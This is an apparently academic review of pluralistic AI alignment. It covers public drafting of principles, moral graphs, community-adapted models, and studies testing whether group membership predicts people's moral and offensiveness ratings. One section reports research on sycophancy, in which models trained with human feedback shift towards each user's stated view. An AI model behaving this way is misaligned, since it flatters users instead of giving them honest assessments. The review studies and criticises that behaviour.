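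Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a related but separate subject, because a model can predict what one user wants without representing disagreement among many, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steering. Under either classification, a chatbot might learn to please each of the 99 members separately without learning anything about the teaching they argue over.

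Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specified both an aim and a real group of people clearly enough to classify. Four studies pursued Overton pluralism for a whole population, but none of the 29 did so for a country or subgroup. A hospital that wanted to understand the range of opinion within one divided community would need something close to the subgroup version. The subgroups in the review are mostly demographic categories, not communities.

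### Fair principles and public drafting

Other proposals try to find principles that people who disagree could accept. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the main task was to identify fair principles for AI, not to discover the true morality. He considered three ways to find them: an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights; choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society, as Rawls proposed; and procedures such as voting.

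This approach gives no community final authority. People outside the 99-member community could reasonably refuse to let its elders decide what a public chatbot says about assisted dying. But they might accept a principle that the chatbot should describe each religion's teaching accurately and mention that its members disagree.

Leibo and colleagues think a morality acceptable to everyone would have to be very thin, if it existed at all. Following a later book by Michael Walzer, they argue that people care as strongly about rules peculiar to their own culture as about rules everyone shares. That is a good reason not to expect universal principles to settle every question. Gabriel's principles could still be useful for deciding how a chatbot should treat people whose particular moralities conflict.

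People may also agree on something unjust. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) points out that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, and that a model that wins raters' approval is aligned with that procedure and "not necessarily with justice". Neuman also considers whether a language model could be closer to impartial than the chooser Rawls imagined, who doesn't know their own identity. Communitarians thought it impossible to remove people's identities in this way, but a model combines writing by people with many identities and has no class or childhood of its own. Neuman admits that some institutions and kinds of writing influence a model more than others. Combining everyone's writing therefore still leaves open how much weight each person should get.

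Developers can also ask the public to write the principles. In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues tried this in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted statements on Polis, an online platform, and voted on each other's. The process favoured statements supported by groups that usually voted differently. The resulting principles could guide Constitutional AI training.

If the 99 members did this, a statement that nobody should pressure a dying person would probably succeed, but the elders' teaching would fail. The principles would then omit the commitment the newspaper attributed to the community.

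*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that such principles are usually vague. One statement from the public process was "The AI should be fun." Others were that it should always do the right thing and that it shouldn't give advice. When several principles apply to a request, the list doesn't specify which should take priority. National constitutions are vague too, but courts build up interpretations of them over time. With publicly drafted principles, the model does most of the interpreting, so the public may have little control over what the principles end up meaning.

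### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose to collect something more specific. They borrow from Charles Taylor's account of strong evaluation and define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but she may *value* a place where they can talk intimately. Their method has four steps:

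1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult request. It asks what she pays attention to in choices of that kind, and summarises her answers on a "values card".
2. A language model writes short stories about people who move from one value to another.
3. Other participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser. If a majority thinks so, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second.
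4. A ranking method that Google developed for web pages gives the highest scores to values that people judged wiser than other highly ranked values.

The researchers call the result a *moral graph*. They tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value's final position was fair.

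The graph also gave some weight to experience. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often described a value the researchers called "informed autonomy". Its position rose as more people took part, although it would have fallen slightly if the researchers had just counted votes for each value.

Klingefjord and colleagues think that many moral conflicts disappear when people look at the values behind their slogans. They treat values as something individuals learn through experience and can recognise as wise in one another. This view leaves little room for a community's authority. In one of their examples, a rule to follow the word of a religious leader corresponds to criteria such as helping a girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. But people who defer to a religious leader may think he has a right to decide, whether or not he is wise. If Ruth accepts the elders'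 teaching because it comes from them, a values card about seeking wise advice would leave out the commitment she shares with them.

The method also relies on majorities more than it appears to, since a majority has to accept each arrow. It depends on GPT-4's stories too, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a persuasive story might make almost any change look wise. They also accept that some conflicts won't have a solution that both sides consider wiser, and suggest voting on these or giving people separate models.

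### Thick values and local conventions

The same three researchers later joined a much larger group, including Gabriel, to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly that preferences carry too little information. If a woman puts her career before her family, her choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A ranking of her preferences also can't show that she values honesty *because* it makes trust possible. Written principles can express such reasons, but an unstructured list of principles can just as easily contain political slogans.

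They want *thick models of value* instead, which would impose some structure on what counts as a value or norm without dictating its content. A model might have to connect a value to the kinds of choices it guides, or explain why one value improves on another. A rule might count as a norm only if the relevant community practises or accepts it. This proposal suits communitarians better than pooling preferences does, because it treats some norms as features of a shared practice and allows people to reason as members of a group.

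But it can be hard to tell whether a community accepts a norm. If developers had inferred norms about women's work from what husbands in Riyadh said and did, they might have built in disapproval that most of the young men didn't privately share. A thick model would need to record who accepts a norm and what people in the community believe about one another. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so it is too early to judge whether it would handle such cases better than a survey.

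Leibo and colleagues give the community more weight. They think an AI system should behave appropriately, and that what is appropriate depends on the setting and the group. In their theory, norms among strangers come from conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. A joke that suits a comedy club may be wrong for a kindergarten, and a single standard that served both would make the model bland everywhere.

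They also reject the idea that a society rests on a deep objective shared by all its members. In their view, people with fundamentally different values live together because they have courts, customs and other ways of managing conflict. This view fits the 99 members well.

Leibo and colleagues propose letting communities adapt their own copies of a general model. The original developer would remain responsible for basic safety, and each community would teach its copy local norms through written rules or further training. The researchers expect this to reduce the need for one model that represents everybody, because people could choose a model that suited them.

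That would do more for a community that disagrees with its neighbours than for one whose members disagree with each other. If the elders adapted the community's chatbot, it could repeat their teaching to 66 people who reject it. Leibo and colleagues want models to keep learning from all their users, not only from those in charge, which would partly answer this objection. But users who scolded the chatbot for doubting the teaching might be hiding their own doubts, like the students who publicly marked down a dissenter they agreed with.

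The theory also doesn't imply that whatever a community considers appropriate is morally right. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also recognise that an extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they think there is no single rule for when the original developer should intervene. Deciding whether to intervene still requires a moral standard from outside the community, perhaps one of the fair principles Gabriel was looking for.

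### When a model agrees with everyone

These proposals all concern what a model learns to represent, but Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that representing many views doesn't help if the model then agrees with each user. Human raters often reward agreement, so RLHF can make a model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear. If Ruth tells the chatbot that assisted dying is always wrong and her neighbour tells it the opposite, each might receive an equally thoughtful defence of their own view. A researcher reading all the conversations would find a wide range of opinion, even though neither Ruth nor her neighbour had encountered any disagreement.

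Vishwarupe and colleagues want models in conversation to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out when reasonable people disagree with it, and change position only in response to reasons. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions and rarely revised their positions in a principled way. Newer models have replaced both, so the result is little evidence of how a chatbot that a hospital would use today behaves.

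A defender of Overton pluralism could answer that a sycophantic model fails to achieve it. Sorensen and colleagues' definition requires the model to present the range of reasonable answers, with no exception for users who have already stated an opinion. This is a fair reply to the claim that the aim is mistaken, but the objection still shows that developers can't test for pluralism only with neutral questions. They would also need to check whether the model still presents the other reasonable views when a user insists that she is right.

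The objection is harder to answer for steerable models, which are supposed to adopt the perspective a user requests. If Ruth asks how the elders would defend their teaching, she needs a faithful answer that isn't constantly interrupted by the other factions' views. The same answer would be flattery if she had asked whether the teaching is right. A developer has to distinguish these requests even though Ruth might phrase them almost identically.

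Vishwarupe and colleagues don't think better conversation removes the need to combine people's judgments. They also admit that someone has to decide which reasons for changing position count as principled. One of the elders might consider a quotation from the founder's manuscript an excellent reason for the chatbot to change its answer, while a doctor at the hospital might consider it no reason at all.

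## Tests of whether group membership predicts a person's values

Suppose the hospital's chatbot has to predict whether Ruth accepts the elders' teaching using only her membership in the 99-member community. The best prediction is that she rejects it, because 66 of the 99 members do, but Ruth accepts it. The chatbot could predict her view correctly if it also had her answers to whether deliberately ending an innocent life is always wrong and whether assisted dying does that. Researchers have made this comparison with real data, mostly ratings of online comments, because those datasets often record who gave each rating.

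### Adding social traits to a person's record

Companies that build software to detect abusive comments pay people to label examples, and the raters often disagree. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, asked whether raters' social traits would help a program predict their ratings. They used 111,780 ratings of 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, in which 5,002 people in the United States had judged whether a comment was toxic. They compared three programs:

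- *Individuals only.* A language model reads each comment, and a separate layer for each rater learns that rater's habits.
- *Individuals and groups.* The program also has a layer for each group of raters with the same gender, age range, level of education or sexual orientation.
- *Individuals and random groups.* The program has the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled the raters among the groups.

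The third program was necessary because extra layers can improve predictions whatever they represent. Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either alternative. For women's ratings, for example, the three programs scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 on a scale from 0 to 100.

All three programs had learned from about 20 ratings by each person, and those ratings may already have reflected much of what a trait such as sex could reveal. The study therefore shows that traits added little to a person's own ratings, but it doesn't show whether they would help predict the ratings of someone who hadn't given any. It also tested only one trait at a time, and the researchers point out that being a man may mean something different for men with different levels of education.

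Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether combinations of traits help predict how a person rates texts. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rating from the text alone, then added the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number that identified the rater. When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, the traits improved its predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number made no substantial difference.

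For people whose ratings the model had never seen, the traits were almost no help. If the model had learned how older women judge politeness, for example, the traits should have helped with new raters too. The researchers found that the earlier gains came mainly from raters whose combination of traits nobody else shared. If only one rater was an Asian man over 60 with a college degree, the model could use that description to identify him and learn how he rated. The traits gave no consistent improvement for raters with the most common combinations.

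Studies have found different results. *Beyond Demographics* discusses earlier work by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which adding people's traits to the text improved predictions, while adding identifying numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. The results may depend on the data and on how researchers build the program.

### Why traits help more with averages

Traits do help with some predictions. In October 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used three datasets to test how well language models predict whether people find a text offensive. In one version, the models saw only the text. In another, they also saw a rater's traits and had to reason about how someone with those traits might react. The researchers then checked the predictions against individual answers, group averages and the average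 of all raters. These are the results for models without special training, on a measure of accuracy where guessing at random scores 50 per cent:

| Whose judgment the models predicted | Without traits | With traits |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Groups of raters | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| All raters together | 67.3% | 69.0% |

Accuracy improved slightly, but the models' estimates of how many people would object improved more. For all raters together, the average squared error of these estimates fell by about a third.

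A trait can help predict a group's average even when it is useless for predicting individual answers. Suppose 35 per cent of people in Hill and 45 per cent of people in Vale, the two hypothetical communities of equal size, find a remark offensive. Where people live then accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. The best guess about anyone is that they aren't offended, whichever community they live in. But a researcher who predicted 40 per cent for both communities would be five percentage points off for each, and a large survey would easily reveal the mistake.

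The real datasets resemble this example. No single trait accounted for more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent. Some of the remaining variation arises because the same person's ratings can change. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of this research by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

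One rater's traits seem to help a model estimate what everyone thinks partly because the models otherwise predicted too much agreement. Without traits, they predicted that fewer than one rater in ten would object to 37 per cent of the texts, but the actual share of such texts was 17 per cent. With traits, the predicted share fell to 26 per cent.

These studies are weak evidence against communitarianism, because age, gender and education define categories of people rather than communities. A category can also contain many communities that influence their members in different ways. A better test would compare people who take part in a practice with people who don't. Xu and Jurgens mention research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic raters, as we would expect if people learn the meaning of such language by living with those who use it. But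 even that difference concerns how people understand words more than what they think is right.

### The groups that predict best

Researchers can also represent a person by her values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict a person's ratings from some of her earlier ratings, a short description of her values that another model had written from those earlier ratings, or a list of her social traits. The earlier ratings generally gave the best predictions. In the four largest datasets, the descriptions preserved more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the earlier ratings. Social traits usually helped little.

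The exception was a survey of Americans' political opinions, where traits predicted opinions better than the descriptions did because the traits included political affiliation. This partly supports the idea that group membership predicts values, since a party is a group with a platform and members who argue about it. But people often choose a party because they already agree with it, so asking for someone's party is close to asking for some of their opinions.

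The researchers then sorted people into groups according to which value description best predicted their ratings. When people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, two such groups, one tolerant of offensive language and one sensitive to it, predicted their answers better than their countries did. In the political survey, four groups predicted answers better than people's self-described ideology did, though these groups largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives.

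These groups are a problem for the idea that prediction can identify the communities that hold moral views. People who tolerate offensive language have no shared institutions, most of them have never met, and they probably don't think of themselves as a group. Each person's ratings still predict the others' well because the researchers grouped them by how they rate. The 99-member community has a council, a teaching and a shared history, but membership poorly predicts what anyone in it thinks about assisted dying. The studies also didn't test whether people hold one another to their judgments, which most accounts of group commitment treat as important.

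A study of a single Reddit forum comes closer to disagreement within a community. Users of the forum describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and other users give a verdict. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, tried to predict 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 users from different kinds of information about them:

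| Information about the user | Accuracy | Score that weights both verdicts equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Comments that mention traits such as age or gender | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Five comments chosen at random | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments on the most similar quarrels | 71.4% | 62.6 |
| All their comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |

About 70 per cent of the verdicts cleared the person who asked, so a program that always did the same would be right just as often. The accuracy figures are therefore less impressive than they look, and the last column is a better guide. It shows a moderate advantage from using a few relevant comments, but none when the program used everything the person had written.

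These users share a practice with its own rules about what to describe and which verdicts are possible, but they reach different verdicts. What each user said about similar quarrels helps predict that user's verdict. A communitarian could say the same about Ruth. Her answers to two questions reveal her view of assisted dying, but choosing those questions for the chatbot to ask requires understanding what her community argues about.

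### Predicting what a community prefers

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested predictions about communities themselves. They argue that one model for everyone marginalises minorities, while a separate model for each person costs too much and has too little data to learn from. They propose representing communities as a middle way, on the premise that members of a social group largely share its values. Their test, published in January 2026, contains 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit forums. Each item consists of a post and about four replies, with an estimate of how users' upvotes were divided among the replies. Seventeen models attempted four tasks:

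1. *Pick the reply the community preferred.* The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed about 25 per cent of the time.
2. *Predict how the upvotes were divided.* The best model's ranking of the replies had a correlation of only 0.17 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.
3. *Write a reply that suits the community.* Three language models, one of which was also a contestant, judged the replies in pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 did best.
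4. *Identify the community from the post, the replies and the votes.* GPT-4o was right 84 per cent of the time.

The last result is less impressive because GPT-4o did 92 per cent as well when Lin and Wei removed the votes. A model can identify a cycling forum from its text without information about which opinions cyclists reward.

The wide spread of upvotes is also evidence against the premise of shared values. Lin and Wei measured this spread by entropy, which is 0 if one reply gets every upvote and highest if all the replies get the same number. The average was 1.54, presumably in bits, since the maximum for four replies is 2 bits but only 1.39 nats, the other common unit. A split of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent has an entropy of about 1.57 bits, so the typical community gave a lot of support to replies other than its favourite.

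This doesn't prove that the communities were divided over values. Users can upvote several replies, so the same people may have supported both the first and the second. Lin and Wei also chose replies with different levels of popularity, which made the splits less even than they might have been. But their formula for estimating upvotes made the splits more even, because it adds the same number of imaginary upvotes to every reply to a post. They had to estimate because Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes looks the same as one with 100 and 95.

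Models did worse with small communities. Lin and Wei attribute this to a shortage of data, though fewer votes may also give a less reliable record of what a community prefers. If either explanation is right, models would probably also do worse with the 99 members, who are more like a small forum than a famous one. Models did best when they saw a community's conversations, less well when they saw a summary of its values, and worst when they saw only basic information about the forum. As with individuals, a community's own words predicted its preferences better than a label did.

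Lin and Wei also trained a small model on the communities' preferences and asked it to predict individuals' answers to social surveys. It did better than the same model without that training, even when the latter was given a description of the individual's social traits. They conclude that we can model a person as a combination of the communities she belongs to.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The researchers compared their model with a list of traits, not with the person's own earlier answers, which were the best predictor in *Value Profiles*. Training on thousands of choices between replies may also help a model predict survey answers even if it learns nothing about particular communities. The researchers could check this by training another model on the same votes after shuffling the community names, as Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled their raters among groups. If the second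 model predicted the answers just as well, the first model's success would not have come from learning about the communities.

### What an upvote measures

A single upvote is very weak evidence of a moral commitment. It takes a second to give, and the voter might simply find a reply funny, well written or kind to a person in trouble. In most forums, people outside the community can vote too. Accountability is part of having a moral commitment, but other users can't see who voted for what, so nobody can later hold a voter to the opinion she supported.

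Votes are better evidence of a norm than of commitment. Users can see which replies earn approval and learn from this what the forum will accept. Secrecy makes votes poor evidence of commitment, but it may be useful here because people have less reason to hide what they think when they vote secretly, as with the anonymous grades in the wine-tasting experiment. However, the total score is usually visible and may still influence the next voter.

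Lin and Wei suggest adding records of moderators' decisions and of how well users follow explicit rules. These would come closer to what communitarians have in mind, because a moderator who removes a comment is enforcing a standard. But even perfect predictions about Reddit would show little about communities that people are born into and can't easily leave. A user who dislikes a forum can quickly leave for another, so its members may agree because those who disagreed have gone. To leave their community, Ruth's neighbours would have to give up their friends and perhaps their families.

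The 17 models include GPT-4o, Grok-4 and two versions of DeepSeek from 2025. Newer models have replaced all four and might score much higher than 40 per cent. It is also hard to know what a good score would be without testing the forums' own members, who might often fail to guess which of four replies had won.

### When models flatten a group

When a language model speaks for a group, its answers can be too uniform as well as inaccurate. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people to test four models on 16 American identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions, such as what they thought about immigration, as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers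 then checked which set of answers the models' responses resembled more.

When the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, they often sounded more like outsiders imitating these groups than like members of them. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a visually impaired person, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because outsiders write much of the text that mentions such groups by name.

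The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to take only three of five possible positions. Models answering as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, but real participants varied more, and one used both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's word choice more random didn't solve the problem, because the model began to write nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's.

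The same thing could easily happen to the 99 members. If a model were trained on the elders' teaching and the newspaper's report, it might condemn assisted dying every time someone asked it to answer as a member. The 66 who disagree never wrote to the newspaper, so there might be no text about their views for the model to learn from.

Newer models have a related problem. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with Americans' answers to 15 Pew Research Center surveys. It tested whether a model told to answer as, for example, a Black Republican uses both traits. If the model ignores one trait, its mistakes should resemble those it makes when given only the other. In 75 to 81 per cent of cases, one trait explained the mistakes better than the two together.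 The researchers calculated that a model that combined traits perfectly would score about 40 per cent on this test, and one that always dropped a trait about 84 per cent. The two newest models scored 79 and 78 per cent, and instructions to use both traits didn't help the models that received them.

Real people's opinions did reflect both traits, and groups became more distinctive as the researchers combined more traits. The models were most likely to fail to account for race and religion, although these had the strongest effects on real opinions. So when traits fail to improve a model's predictions, the problem may lie in the model. But the real effects weren't large. Religion was the strongest influence on most topics, but on average only about 9 per cent of a religious group would have had to change their answers to match the general population, compared with 7 per cent for political parties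 and 4 per cent for men and women. As in the international surveys, such broad categories may hide bigger differences between actual congregations.

Models may also ignore group identity altogether when answering moral questions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge 131 ethical scenarios as 1,144 invented characters, each with 26 attributes. A character's politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. In 17 of the scenarios, one model gave the same answer for every character. The study had no human answers for comparison, but it would be surprising if politics made so little difference to people's moral judgments.

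Longer descriptions don't seem to solve the problem. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that simulated people became more alike as their descriptions grew more detailed, and that the extra detail did not preserve disagreement within groups. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the assumption that a person's identity is a fixed attribute. People behave differently in different settings. Ruth might defend the elders to a journalist and question them at home, and a model that always answers as "a member of the community" would leave out one of these.

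A person's own record is also a limited guide to their views. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", simulations of particular people. The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 measures, and the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was only about 0.2. That correlation accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people, so a hospital that consulted Ruth's twin would learn very little about how her views differ from her neighbours'.
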